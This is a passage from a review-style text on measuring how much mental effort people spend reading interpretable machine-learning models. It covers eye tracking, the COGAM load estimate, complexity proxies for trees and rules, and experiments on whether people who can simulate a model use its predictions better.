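People fill in the questionnaire after the task, so it cannot show which step was hard, as *Quantification of Cognitive States via Eye Tracking* points out. Their answers also depend on what they compare the task with. A question's wording can make it measure something other than effort. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) measures germane load by asking how each explanation enhanced people's understanding of a decision, but a person could answer that it helped a great deal after spending almost no effort on it.

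### Secondary tasks, eyes and pupils

In a secondary-task experiment, people do something else while they read the model, such as pressing a key whenever they hear a tone. The researchers record how slowly people respond and how many tones they miss. Slow responses suggest that the model leaves little attention to spare, but people also respond slowly when they decide that the tones are unimportant, and they get faster with practice. If the second task is remembering digits, it probably interferes more with adding up a points score than with following a tree, so it could make the score seem harder to use than it would be in an office. The second task also adds work of its own, which may change how people read the model.

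Eye trackers record where people look, for how long, and how wide their pupils are. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing* lists pupil dilation and blink rate among the most reliable physiological measures, partly because a camera can record them without attaching anything to the person. Pupils widen as mental work increases. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* reports that this response starts 100 to 200 milliseconds after the work begins, so pupil width can track a reader's effort from step to step, which a questionnaire cannot do.

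Mental effort is hard to measure from the pupil because its effect is small and many other things also change pupil size. *Cognition in the cockpit* reports that mental activity changes the pupil's diameter by 0.1 to 0.5 mm, while light changes it by several millimetres. If a researcher compared a tree on a white screen with a table on a grey one, any difference in pupil size could be due to the screens' brightness. Emotional arousal, age, lack of sleep, caffeine and alcohol also affect the pupil. Researchers usually report the percentage change from each person's baseline, which corrects for stable differences between people but not for changes in brightness or mood during the experiment.

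Gaze is easier to record, even over the internet. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) used participants' webcams to study how people judge solutions to combinatorial problems, and obtained usable gaze data from 70 of 73 people. But people may look at one part of a display for a long time because it is confusing, important or interesting.

### COGAM

Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, tried to estimate mental load from the display itself. They worked with generalized additive models, which people usually see as a page of line charts, one per feature. Earlier research on graphs suggested that people divide a line into pieces where it changes direction. Abdul and colleagues therefore defined a visual chunk as a stretch of curve between turning points, so a curve with three turning points has four chunks. For features with a straight-line effect, the display can show a straight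 line chart or a "lollipop", a dot on a stick whose position gives the coefficient. The estimated load is

chunks in curved charts + α × straight line charts + β × lollipops

An experiment to find α and β timed 305 people as each studied one of 27 displays until they were ready to answer questions from memory. In the fitted model, the logarithm of reading time rose by 0.039 for each curved chunk, 0.071 for each straight line chart and 0.048 for each lollipop. Together with age and how well people remembered the display, these counts explained 34% of the variation.

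The calibration is weaker than it looks because the paper's values for α and β do not follow from the same calculation. The paper gives α as 1.83, which matches the ratio of 0.071 to 0.039. The same calculation gives about 1.2 for β, which would mean that a lollipop chart takes more effort to read than a curved chunk. The paper instead gives β as 0.686, which is close to the ratio of a lollipop chart's effort to a straight line chart's.

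The chunk count is also a problem. In the original regression, which counted curved charts and curved chunks separately, each additional chart added 0.385, but each additional chunk subtracted 0.073 when the number of charts stayed the same. The two counts rose almost in step across the displays, at about 3.4 chunks per chart, so Abdul and colleagues merged them and got the positive figure of 0.039. Their data therefore show that people take longer over a page with more curved charts, but not that more bends in a chart slow them down.

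The program that uses this estimate is also called COGAM, short for Cognitive-GAM. It fits many versions of an additive model, smoothing some curves, straightening others and dropping weak features. The designer then picks a version with a low estimated load and high accuracy. Abdul and colleagues compared one such version with a sparse linear model and a full additive model, all predicting house prices in Boston. Each participant studied one display, rated the mental effort, and drew some of the relationships from memory. They then saw the display again and said how much the price would change if a feature went from one value to another.

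| Measure | Sparse linear model | COGAM | Full additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | shorter | shorter | longest |
| Self-reported effort | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Drawing from memory | better | better | worst |
| Error on what-if questions | largest | middle | smallest |

The linear model was quick to read and easy to remember, but it was the worst for what-if questions. Readers had to multiply a coefficient by the change in the feature, and some participants complained about the arithmetic. With a curve, they could read off two heights and compare them. A designer who minimised only reading time would have picked the wrong display for anyone who needed to answer such questions.

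The instruments also gave conflicting results. Reading times differed between displays, but people rated their effort at about 5.8 out of 7 whichever display they saw. Abdul and colleagues suggest that everyone found the task demanding, and that people who had seen only one display had nothing to compare it with. The paper gives contradictory accounts of which display people found easiest to understand. Its participants were unusually good at reading charts, since only 398 of the 1,858 people who started passed the screening test.

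Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, found a much closer fit with ratings. They showed 57 people a total of 144 single charts, with all context removed, and collected ratings of mental effort from 1 to 9. Their best formula uses only the number of kinks, meaning turning points:

rating = 1.724 + 1.377 × ln(1 + kinks)

The formula predicts an average rating of 4.4 for a chart with 6 kinks and 7.1 for one with 50. It explains 86.4% of the variation, compared with 34% for COGAM's reading times, but each rating it predicts is an average over at least 12 people, which removes most of the differences between readers. When individuals had to choose which of two charts was more demanding, they chose the one with more kinks 75.4% of the time. The ratings may also partly reflect how bumpy a chart looks. Kruschel and colleagues report a strong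 correlation between predicted load and the number of people who misread values, which is some evidence against this, though they call the analysis preliminary.

### Effort spent on the interface

Some of a reader's effort goes into operating the display rather than following the model. Sankaran describes two "gulfs of interaction", a term from 1985 work on interface design by Edwin Hutchins and colleagues. In his version, the gulf of execution is the time a program takes to respond to the user's input, and the gulf of evaluation is the time the user takes to understand the output and decide on the next change. In the original work, the gulf of execution also included the difficulty of turning a goal into actions the program accepts.

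Suppose the officer wants to know what would happen if an applicant's debt ratio fell below 40%. If the debt ratio is three menus deep in the software and the score takes ten seconds to recalculate, the gulf of execution is wide. If the screen then shows "score: 1" without the cut-off, the officer has to look that up, which widens the gulf of evaluation. Timing the whole task would count this extra effort as part of what the model requires, even though the interface causes it.

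*NeuroViz* (2026) measured interface effort by comparing seven tools that visualise neural networks on four NASA-TLX components. Its new tool, also called NeuroViz, had the lowest average workload (1.68). The tools differed significantly overall, but the effect was small (Kendall's W = 0.151, on a scale from 0 to 1). The reported statistics imply a sample of about 31 people.

The paper reports that no difference between NeuroViz and any other single tool survived correction for multiple comparisons. But it appears to have corrected twice, by multiplying the p-values by six and dividing the threshold by six. With one correction, NeuroViz had a significantly lower workload than at least three of the other tools (Netron, CNN Explainer and GAN Lab), with large effects (r of about 0.66 to 0.67). Its workload was not distinguishable from that of TensorFlow Playground (r = 0.08).

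### Recent measurements of people reading explanations

Most recent workload studies give people explanations of a black box rather than a glass-box model. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) tested three explanation formats for Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses which settings to try next when each trial is expensive. Among 213 participants, explanations significantly reduced mental demand and effort on the NASA-TLX. The same people worked with and without explanations, so practice may account for part of the reduction. The format made no detectable difference to the overall score (p = 0.89) and, based on the test statistic, explained about 0.1% of the variation between people.

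Format did affect simulation accuracy in *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026), a study in which 340 people completed 27,600 trials, about 81 each. Participants predicted the output of a neural network that classified wines or mushrooms from six attributes, and also tried to change the output by changing one attribute. To help them, they had a list of weights, a small decision tree, or both. In an earlier study with 24 students, the researchers had replaced labels such as "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that people could not rely on what they already knew.

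Weights helped most with the wines, whose attributes had roughly linear effects, and trees helped most with the mushrooms, whose attributes did not. People did worse on the what-if task than on plain prediction. Trees were harder to use from memory than when people could see them, which lowered accuracy, but weights showed no such difference. An officer with the model on a card at their desk might therefore do best with a tree, while one who has to remember it might do better with weights.

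The students in the earlier study had described seven strategies for these tasks, including rough arithmetic with the weights and noting which way each attribute pushed the answer. Rawshan and colleagues built a computer model of a reader who picks a strategy by weighing the chance of being right against the time the strategy takes. This model matched people's answers better than standard machine-learning models did. If people do choose how hard to think in this way, their response times reflect their choice of strategy as well as the demands of the explanation.

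*Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) shows why low workload is hard to interpret. In its experiment, 288 people accepted or rejected eight loan applications with different kinds of AI advice. When the AI's stated confidence was high, people relied on it more and reported less mental load. Participants found counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change for a different outcome, less understandable than other kinds, yet these explanations lowered their load when the AI was right. People who enjoy effortful thinking did not differ significantly from others in accuracy or load.

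Part of the reduction in effort may come from people who accepted the advice without working through the explanation. A workload score alone cannot identify these people, but a researcher could by asking each participant to predict the AI's output for a new applicant. Someone who had skipped the explanation would have little basis for a prediction.

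## Estimating effort by counting parts and steps

All the measurements in the last section need human participants, which makes them slow and expensive. A tree-fitting algorithm may compare thousands of candidate trees, too many to test each one on people. Modellers therefore use proxies, which are quantities that a computer can calculate from the model alone and that modellers hope rise and fall with the effort a reader would spend. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that researchers should check a proxy against people before relying on it.

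### Four proxies for one rule

The simplest proxy for effort is model size, the number of components in a model. Another is average path length, the number of splits a case passes through in a decision tree, averaged over the cases the tree will handle. Mike Wu and colleagues used it in 2018 as a training penalty for neural networks. They fitted a decision tree to the network's predictions, measured the tree's average path length, and added a multiple of it to the network's error. Path length jumps whenever the tree gains or loses a split, and ordinary training cannot handle such jumps, so they trained a second network to produce a smooth estimate of path length from the first network's weights. The penalty favors networks that a small tree can approximate. But it reflects the effort of reading the tree, so it is relevant to the network only if the approximation is good.

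Dylan Slack and colleagues proposed operation count in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They rewrote the models' prediction routines in plain Python and counted each arithmetic and yes-or-no operation as the program ran. At each split in a tree, the program fetches a number from memory (which they count as arithmetic), checks whether it has reached a leaf, and makes the comparison. In their example, one input passes 5 splits and takes 17 operations, while another input to the same tree passes 10 splits and takes 32. Both totals equal three operations per split plus two more, presumably a last fetch and a last check at the leaf.

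The Boolean complexity of a rule about yes-or-no features is the number of times features appear, counting repeats, in the shortest formula for the rule that uses only "and", "or" and "not". The formula "(A and B) or (A and not B)" shortens to "A", so its complexity is 1. "(A and B) or (not A and not B)" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. The original lender's rule, "L or (D and Y)", has a complexity of 3.

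The table shows all four proxies for three forms of the lender's rule. As before, 10% of applicants have late payments, and D and Y each hold half the time. The operations for the points score are three fetches, three multiplications, two additions and a comparison.

| Form of the rule | Model size | Average path length | Average operation count | Boolean complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree with L at the top | 3 splits | 2.35 | 9.05 | 3 |
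| Tree with D at the top | 4 splits | 2.25 | 8.75 | 3 |
| Points score | 3 weights, 1 cut-off | none | 9 | 3 |

Size and average path length rank the two trees in opposite orders. Boolean complexity is the same for all three forms, because it depends only on the function and not on how the function is presented to a reader.

For trees like these, operation count is path length in different units, so it ranks any two trees in the same order as path length does. It is more useful for comparing different kinds of model, but then the result depends on which steps we count. The first tree and the points score have almost the same operation count in the table, but if we leave out the fetches and the leaf checks, the tree takes 2.35 operations and the score takes 6. Leaving them out is probably closer to what a person does with a printed tree, since nobody needs a separate step to see that a box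 is a leaf.

### Operation count tested on 930 people

Slack and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and analysed responses from the 930 who answered a simple addition question correctly and said they had really tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with one hidden layer of three units. The researchers trained these models on invented data with two, three or five features, named only by letters so nobody could use outside knowledge.

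The trees appeared as ordinary diagrams. For the other two models, people filled in worksheets, multiplying across each line and adding down the page, with one page per layer for the neural network. After giving the model's output for one input, they saw a slightly changed input and had to give the new output. For this what-if question, they could look at their earlier calculations but had no blanks for redoing them. Half of the correct answers were "yes", so guessing would get about 465 of the 930 right.

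| People who answered correctly | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 717 (77%) | 592 (64%) | 556 (60%) |
| What-if question | 719 (77%) | 579 (62%) | 499 (54%) |
| Both | 594 (64%) | 425 (46%) | 337 (36%) |

These percentages overstate how many people could work out the models' outputs. If everyone who failed to work out the output guessed, 77% correct would mean that only about 54% of people had worked it out for the tree. The same correction gives 27% for logistic regression and 20% for the neural network. The correction is rough because someone who makes a small arithmetic error can still end up on the right side of the cut-off.

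People executed the neural network significantly better than chance, and they did not do significantly better or worse with logistic regression. But when asked what a small change to the input would do, they did no better than guessing with the network, while they still did clearly better than chance with logistic regression.

Slack and colleagues preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the operation count rose. Time did rise with the operation count for all three models, most clearly in the simulation task, and some people needed more than 30 minutes for a neural network. This increase is not very surprising, since the worksheets made people carry out the operations one by one.

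The second prediction held clearly only for trees. A tree's operation count varies with the input, so the experiment covered a wide range of counts for trees. For logistic regression and neural networks, the count depends only on the size of the model, and the ranges were narrow. These two ranges also did not overlap, so it is unclear whether people found the networks harder because they had more operations or because they were networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model above about 100 operations, but they call for further tests before anyone relies on this figure, because only neural networks were that large.

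### One path or the whole tree

For trees, the best count depends on the reader's task. *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues, 2016) measured people's performance on several tasks using trees with 3 to 11 leaves. Sixty-nine people classified cases, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. The participants were data-mining researchers, computing students and other IT specialists.

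When people classified a case, the depth of the leaf they had to reach mattered most. Piltaver and colleagues ran 18 comparisons in which this depth increased while the number of leaves and the number of branches per split stayed the same. People took significantly longer in 13 of them and rated the question significantly harder in 16. They did not make more mistakes, because the questions were easy enough that most errors were accidental.

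The number of leaves affected classification less than depth did. The difference was smaller when people had to check whether the tree agreed with a given rule or find unusual cases, because both tasks require looking at more of the tree.

For overall ratings, the order was reversed. People rated how comprehensible 11 whole trees were, and the researchers compared the average ratings with various counts:

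| Count | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Sum of the depths of all leaves | 0.74 |
| Depth of the deepest leaf | 0.57 |
| Branches per split | 0.17 |

A correlation of 0.97 is very high, but it comes from 11 small trees, none of which people found difficult on average. It also concerns what people think of a tree, so one chosen for a loan officer by its number of leaves would look easy but might still have long paths for the most common applicants. As a partial remedy, Piltaver and colleagues suggest weighting each leaf by the share of cases that reach it. Averaging the depths of the leaves with these weights gives the average path length.

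### New concepts and repeated variables

Some parts of a model take more effort to read than others. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured the effort required by different parts of decision sets, which are unordered collections of if-then rules. They wrote the rules by hand. In one version, the rules predicted which meals an alien would like in various settings, and in the other, which medicines would treat an alien's symptoms. They used aliens so that people could not rely on what they already knew about food or medicine.

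Each person did three tasks. In simulation, they gave a recommendation that followed from the rules. In verification, they checked a recommendation that someone else had made. In the counterfactual task, they said whether the recommendation's correctness would change if one fact about the alien changed.

Each version had three experiments. The first varied the number of rules (2, 5 or 10) and the number of terms in each rule's output (2 or 5). The second varied the number of intermediate concepts (1, 3 or 5), and the third varied how often the relevant facts appeared in the rules (2 to 5 times).

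An intermediate concept is a combination of facts that the rules use as a unit. For example, the lender could define "exposed" as "high debt ratio and young account" and write rules about exposed applicants. Lage and colleagues call this an explicit concept. If the lender instead writes out "high debt ratio and young account" in each rule, the concept is implicit.

The researchers recruited 900 people, 150 for each of the six experiments, but more than half failed the practice questions. The analysis covers 367 people, between 52 and 70 per experiment. The table gives the estimated change in response time, in seconds, counting only correct answers.

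| Change to the rules | Medicine version | Meal version |
|---|---|---|
| One more rule | +1.2 | +1.0 |
| One more term in each output | +2.4 | +1.6 |
| One more intermediate concept | +6.0 | +5.9 |
| Concepts written out instead of named | −13.0 | −7.9 |
| One more appearance of the relevant facts | +1.9 (not significant) | +0.9 (not significant) |

By Lage and colleagues' p-values, the effects of rules and output terms were significant only in the medicine version, although they write that this was true only of the meal version. Both p-values are below 0.0001 in the medicine version, while those in the meal version, 0.003 and 0.04, are not significant after correction for the many tests they ran.

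Concepts took much more effort than repeated facts because a person who reads that an applicant is "exposed" has to find the definition, check each fact in it, remember the result, and go back to the rule. With a repeated fact, the reader already knows whether it holds and only has to find it, which the display made easier by colouring the conditions.

The design of the experiment probably also explains part of why additional concepts took more effort than additional rules. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), a longer report on the same experiments, Lage and colleagues explain that people needed every concept to reach the answer. In the experiment on size, each relevant fact appeared three times however many rules there were, so most of a ten-rule set was irrelevant to any one question. Additional concepts therefore lengthened the run, while additional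 rules mostly increased the size of the model.

The researchers had expected people to work faster with named concepts than with concepts written out in full, but they found the reverse. They suggest that the definitions made the rules harder to scan, or that people would rather read one long line than two short ones. Another possible reason is that each named concept appeared only twice in the rules. If a concept combines m facts and appears k times, writing it out takes km terms, while naming it takes m terms for the definition, one for the name, and k for the uses. For a concept that combines two facts, naming takes 5 terms instead of 4 if the concept is used twice, but 13 instead of 20 if it is used ten times. A name that readers already know should help more, and Lage and colleagues cite work by Schmid and others in which recognisable intermediate concepts sometimes made programs faster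 to simulate.

None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. The instructions were to put accuracy before speed, so people seem to have handled harder questions by taking longer. But they got counterfactual questions wrong significantly more often than simulation questions.

The estimates also rest on very few models. For each combination of settings, the researchers wrote a single rule set and then shuffled its terms between tasks. The ten-rule sets may have been unusually easy or hard for reasons unrelated to the number of rules.

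### A formula fitted to people's answers

If some parts take more effort to understand than others, a proxy can weight them differently, using weights estimated from experiments. Virgolin and colleagues did this for mathematical formulas with the online quiz described earlier. Each respondent answered eight questions about formulas drawn from a set of 1,000, and the quiz collected 2,672 answers.

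The researchers reduced each formula to four counts and pooled the answers for formulas with the same counts. They dropped groups with fewer than ten answers, which left 73. They fitted their linear model to these groups, with a penalty on its coefficients. To test the model, they left out one group at a time and predicted it from the others. They averaged the coefficients from the 73 rounds to get the formula we saw earlier.

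That formula starts at 79.1 points and subtracts some for each part. Operations also count towards size, so it subtracts 0.7 points in total for an addition or multiplication, and 0.2 for a variable or constant. It subtracts 4.1 for a square root or a cosine, and another 4.5 if that function applies directly to another such function.

One of the quiz questions used the formula

(5x₁ + 1) / cos(x₂ − 3.14)

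and asked for its approximate value when x₁ is 8 and x₂ is 6.28. (The answer is −41.) The formula contains two variables and three constants, which cost 1 point together, four arithmetic operations, which cost 2.8, and a cosine, which costs 4.1. The score is therefore 79.1 − 1 − 2.8 − 4.1 = 71.2.

A weighted sum of k features has 2k variables and weights, k multiplications and k − 1 additions. Its score is 79.8 − 1.8k, so a sum of five features scores 70.8. According to people's answers, the formula with the cosine is therefore about as readable as a five-feature linear model, although a plain operation count would be 5 for the formula and 9 for the linear model.

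The weights are unreliable for formulas much larger than those in the quiz. They give a linear model with 45 features a score of −1.2, but the score is the share of correct answers multiplied by confidence, so it cannot be negative. Virgolin and colleagues limited their formulas to four levels of operations, which allows at most 16 variables and constants, while this model has 90. Most people could probably work through the linear model with a calculator, though slowly, and the quiz did not score speed.

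Virgolin and colleagues nevertheless found the score useful in training. They compared a search for formulas that predict well and have a high readability score with the usual search for formulas that predict well and are short. On 13 regression problems, the first search found formulas that were as accurate or significantly more accurate at the same level of trade-off. They call these formulas "arguably more interpretable", but a test on readers would support a stronger claim.

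### Boolean complexity and learning

The weights in a readability formula are specific to the people who took the quiz. Boolean complexity needs no weights, and its main support comes from psychology. In 1961, Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins studied how people learn categories defined by three yes-or-no features, with four objects inside each category and four outside. These categories fall into six types. The first type was the easiest to learn, followed by the second, then the next three, which were about equally hard, and then the sixth.

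Jacob Feldman noticed that their Boolean complexities are 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which is exactly the right order. In *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (2000), he extended the experiment to 41 types of category with three or four features to test whether this was a coincidence.

The 215 participants learned to recognise invented species of amoeba, which differed in the shape, size, shading and number of their nuclei. For each species, they saw all members and non-members on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds. They then classified every possible amoeba from memory.

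People made more mistakes as Boolean complexity rose. They also did better when the smaller group was labelled as the species and the larger group as everything else. Together these two factors explained about half of the variation in performance. Feldman calls subjective difficulty "directly proportional" to Boolean complexity, but also says that the remaining variation, which was largest for categories with four features, points to unknown strategies. Chater's commentary, *The logic of human learning* (2000), called the result important but restricted to Boolean concepts, and asked how far it would generalise.

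The main difficulty in applying this result to interpretable models is that the participants learned from examples and had no description to read. The result is more relevant to a loan officer who has to memorise the lender's rule than to one who has it printed on a card.

Boolean complexity also overstates the difficulty of rules that involve counting. A standard result about such formulas shows that "at least five of nine warning signs" needs a length of at least 25. Most people would find this rule easier to learn than its length implies, because they can count, while the formula can use only "and", "or" and "not". There is also no known fast method for finding the shortest formula, and Feldman used approximate methods even for his small categories.

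### Differences that the counts miss

The counts so far compare models in roughly the same format. Johan Huysmans and colleagues compared formats directly in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (2011). They asked business students with no experience of the formats to classify a case, check a statement against a model, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They recorded accuracy, response time and confidence. The results favoured decision tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case.

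A table usually has at least as many parts as a tree for the same rule. The lender's table has eight rows and its tree has three splits, so from model size we would have predicted the opposite result. A reader can go straight to the matching entry in a table and can compare two tables entry by entry. A count of components doesn't measure how easy it is to find the right row.

The advantage of tables may not extend far beyond credit scoring, the domain of the study. Lage and colleagues cite an earlier study by Subramanian and others in which people preferred trees to tables for games.

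The way a tree is presented can matter as much as its size. Piltaver and colleagues showed people pairs of trees and asked which was more comprehensible, on a scale from −3 to 3. A tree with 4 leaves was favoured over one with 10 leaves by 1.92 points on average. With the number of leaves unchanged, a coloured diagram was favoured over a plain-text version of the same tree by 2.31, and meaningful names for features and outcomes were favoured over random names by 1.54.

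Counts also leave out differences between readers. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to find unusual cases in a tree, data-mining experts were right 89% of the time, while students who had taken at least an introductory data-mining course were right 64% of the time. On plain classification, the experts were only about two seconds faster.

Not all readers want the smallest model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, mention a case described by Nada Lavrač in which doctors preferred longer decision trees to shorter ones.

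### People inside the training loop

If no proxy suits every problem, a modeller could instead run experiments with people during training. Lage and colleagues developed a way to do this without thousands of experiments. Their method first collects a large set of models that are accurate enough, which requires no people. They trained 500 decision trees on each of two datasets, requiring 95% accuracy at predicting whether mushrooms are poisonous and 80% at predicting whether people earn more than $50,000 a year.

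The method then looks for the tree whose predictions people can work out fastest. It tests one tree on people and uses the result to estimate response times for the others, on the assumption that trees that rely on similar features take similar times. Each estimate comes with a measure of uncertainty. The next tree to test is the one with the lowest value of

estimated time − uncertainty

Suppose one tree has an estimated time of 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2, and another has an estimate of 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6. Subtracting the uncertainty from each estimate gives 18 and 16, so the program gives people the second tree next. Its estimated time is higher, but it has a better chance of turning out to be very fast. The program then updates all its estimates and picks again.

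The participants were machine-learning graduate students and postdocs, seven for the income data and nine for the mushroom data. They answered eight questions about each of ten trees. Response times fell as the search went on. Practice doesn't seem to explain this, since one person who repeated the same quiz ten times got only about two seconds faster.

The researchers also calculated four proxies for each tree, which the search did not use: the number of nodes, the average path length, the number of features in the tree, and the average number of different features on a path. The search found a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths for the mushroom dataset, and one with the fewest features for the income dataset. A modeller who had chosen a single proxy in advance might therefore have chosen the wrong one for one of the datasets.

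This evidence is only suggestive, because the samples were too small for any of the differences to be statistically significant, and each search ran only once with people. A larger sample would have been hard to get. In a pilot study with online workers, two trees with different path lengths took 31.6 and 30.9 seconds on average, with standard errors of 2 to 3 seconds. The researchers estimated that a complete search with such samples would cost about $1,000 and decided against it.

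They got firmer results from simulations in which one proxy stood in for the human reader. The tree that scored best on a different proxy sometimes ranked very low on that one. Estimating the right proxy from a small sample of cases worked better than calculating the wrong one exactly. If response time matters most, asking people about a few cases may therefore be better than minimising a precise count of something else.

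### What a count can rank

Counts are most reliable for ranking models of the same format by how long they take to use on the same task. The parts to count are those the reader has to visit to do the task. These are the splits along one path when the reader makes a single prediction from a tree, and closer to all the leaves when the reader checks the whole tree. In a rule set, they include the definitions the reader has to look up.

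In these experiments, counts predicted how long people took better than they predicted how many mistakes people made. Counts can still help estimate effort, because effort is the work needed to reach a given accuracy. If people stay equally accurate but need ten more seconds, the model requires more effort. But a modeller cannot tell from a count alone how often loan officers will misread a model.

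A ranking also doesn't determine how large a model may be. Each additional rule took people about a second in the experiments with aliens, but there is no reason to expect the same figure in a bank. The limit of 100 operations is no better established. A lender can rank ten decision trees by a count, but it needs to time some loan officers using them before deciding which are short enough.

Rankings across formats are much less reliable because they depend on how many splits take as much effort as one multiplication. That number can vary with the data, as the results for wines and mushrooms in the 2026 experiment by Rawshan and colleagues suggest.

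A proxy can also fail when an algorithm minimises it. If the lender offers its "stability index" as a feature, an algorithm that penalises splits will tend to choose the index, since one split on it can replace many splits on plain facts such as income. A modeller can guard against this by fixing the list of features before training and by testing the finished model on a few of the people who will read it.

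## Whether people who can simulate a model use it better

A lender that gives its loan officers a short rule on a card usually wants them to do more than reproduce its output correctly. It hopes that officers who can follow the rule will accept its predictions when they are right and overrule them when they are wrong. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) likewise lists when to trust a model and when to override it among the decisions that interpretability can inform.

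Much of the appeal of parsimony and simulatability comes from the assumption that people who can simulate a model use it better, but this could easily be false. A loan officer who works out a model's prediction learns what its output will be. To overrule that output, the officer also needs a reason to think it is wrong, which usually comes from facts the model leaves out. For example, an applicant's two late payments might both be due to a bank's error, and an officer who is busy applying the rule may not notice this.

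### Pricing apartments with a model's help

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested the assumption in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people from an online job marketplace. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. The simpler version of the model used two features:

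price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

The other version kept these three numbers and added coefficients for six more features, such as the number of bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. The researchers showed the coefficients to some people and hid them from others, which made four groups, one for each combination of two or eight features and visible or hidden coefficients. A fifth group had no model.

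Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The four groups with a model also saw the same predictions, rounded to the nearest $100,000, for every apartment but one. Any difference in behaviour between these four groups therefore came from how the model looked.

Participants first practised on ten apartments, with the actual sale price as feedback. Then they saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The researchers calculated two distances:

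simulation error = |model's prediction − guess at the prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − own estimate of the price|

On the first ten apartments, a small deviation was desirable, because the model was more accurate than the participants. A large deviation was desirable on the last two, because the formula priced them too high. It adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. One of the two apartments was a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 but which the two-feature formula prices at $1,190,000. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives $1,516,000 for it, but only $816,000 for the same apartment with one bathroom.

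### Better simulation without better use

As the researchers had predicted, people with the visible two-feature model had the lowest simulation error in the first experiment (t = −12.06, p < 0.001). But on the ordinary apartments, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people with the hidden eight-feature model (t = 0.67, p = 0.5). The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000, so it could have missed a smaller one. People with any version of the model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done even better by copying the model's predictions.

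For the invented apartment, people who could see the coefficients gave estimates closer to the model's inflated prediction than people who could not (p = 0.003). That apartment has no true price, so calling the prediction a mistake depends partly on common sense about bathrooms and partly on the lower estimates from people who had no model. The results for the real apartment were less consistent. Seeing the coefficients made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, but the people who saw them made larger errors about the sale price.

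People shown the visible eight-feature model did worst. They had a higher simulation error than the other three groups (t = 7.96, p < 0.001), their estimates differed most from the model's on ordinary apartments (p = 0.018), and they made the largest errors in estimating prices (p = 0.007). Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues noticed this pattern only after running the experiment, but it appeared again in the second experiment.

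These people had the complete formula and could have computed the model's prediction exactly with eight multiplications and a sum, while people with hidden coefficients had to guess from examples. But participants earned the same $2.50 whatever they answered, so most of them probably made a rough estimate instead of doing the arithmetic. The eight-feature model is simulatable in Lipton's sense, since anyone with a calculator could work through it in a minute or two, but the experiment measured what people did with the effort they were willing to spend.

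The table summarises the four experiments. The fourth column compares the visible two-feature model with the hidden eight-feature one on ordinary apartments. The last column compares visible with hidden coefficients on the invented apartment.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Followed the model more closely? | Corrected the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | original design | no (p = 0.5) | less (p = 0.003) |
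| 2 | 750 | prices divided by ten | no (p = 0.63) | less (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | own estimate before seeing the model | no (p = 0.38) | no difference (p = 0.85) |
| 4 | 800 | no guessing at the prediction; warnings for half the people | not tested | less without a warning (p < 0.001), no difference with one (p = 0.996) |

The second experiment scaled the prices down to ordinary American levels, in case New York prices had confused people. The results barely changed.

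### Why visible coefficients hid a mistake

In the third experiment, people estimated all twelve prices before they knew that a model existed. They then saw the model and could revise their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,200,000 and moves to $1,000,000 has given the model a weight of 0.5. This measure distinguishes people who moved towards the model from people who already agreed with it. The weight also did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.2).

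That comparison changes both the number of features and the visibility of the coefficients. The paper's appendix also gives results for visibility alone, though this was not a preregistered comparison for this question. The signs of the reported statistics imply that the effect of visibility on ordinary apartments changed direction between experiments. In the first experiment, people who saw the coefficients made predictions further from the model's (p = 0.016). In the third, their predictions were closer to the model's (p = 0.041) and they gave its advice more weight (p = 0.001). Visible coefficients may therefore help people use a good prediction if they have already made their own estimate.

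Seeing the coefficients also no longer made people worse at correcting the model's mistakes. One of two explanations Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues offered for the change is information overload. People looking at coefficients may fail to notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom, and estimating the price first would have made them look at the apartment.

The other explanation is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number just seen or written down. In the first two experiments, people could see their guess at the model's prediction while they estimated the price. Those who simulated the model well therefore had a number on the screen that was far too high as a price. People with hidden coefficients often wrongly assumed that the model would account for the strange layout, so they guessed too low a prediction, which gave them a better anchor for the price.

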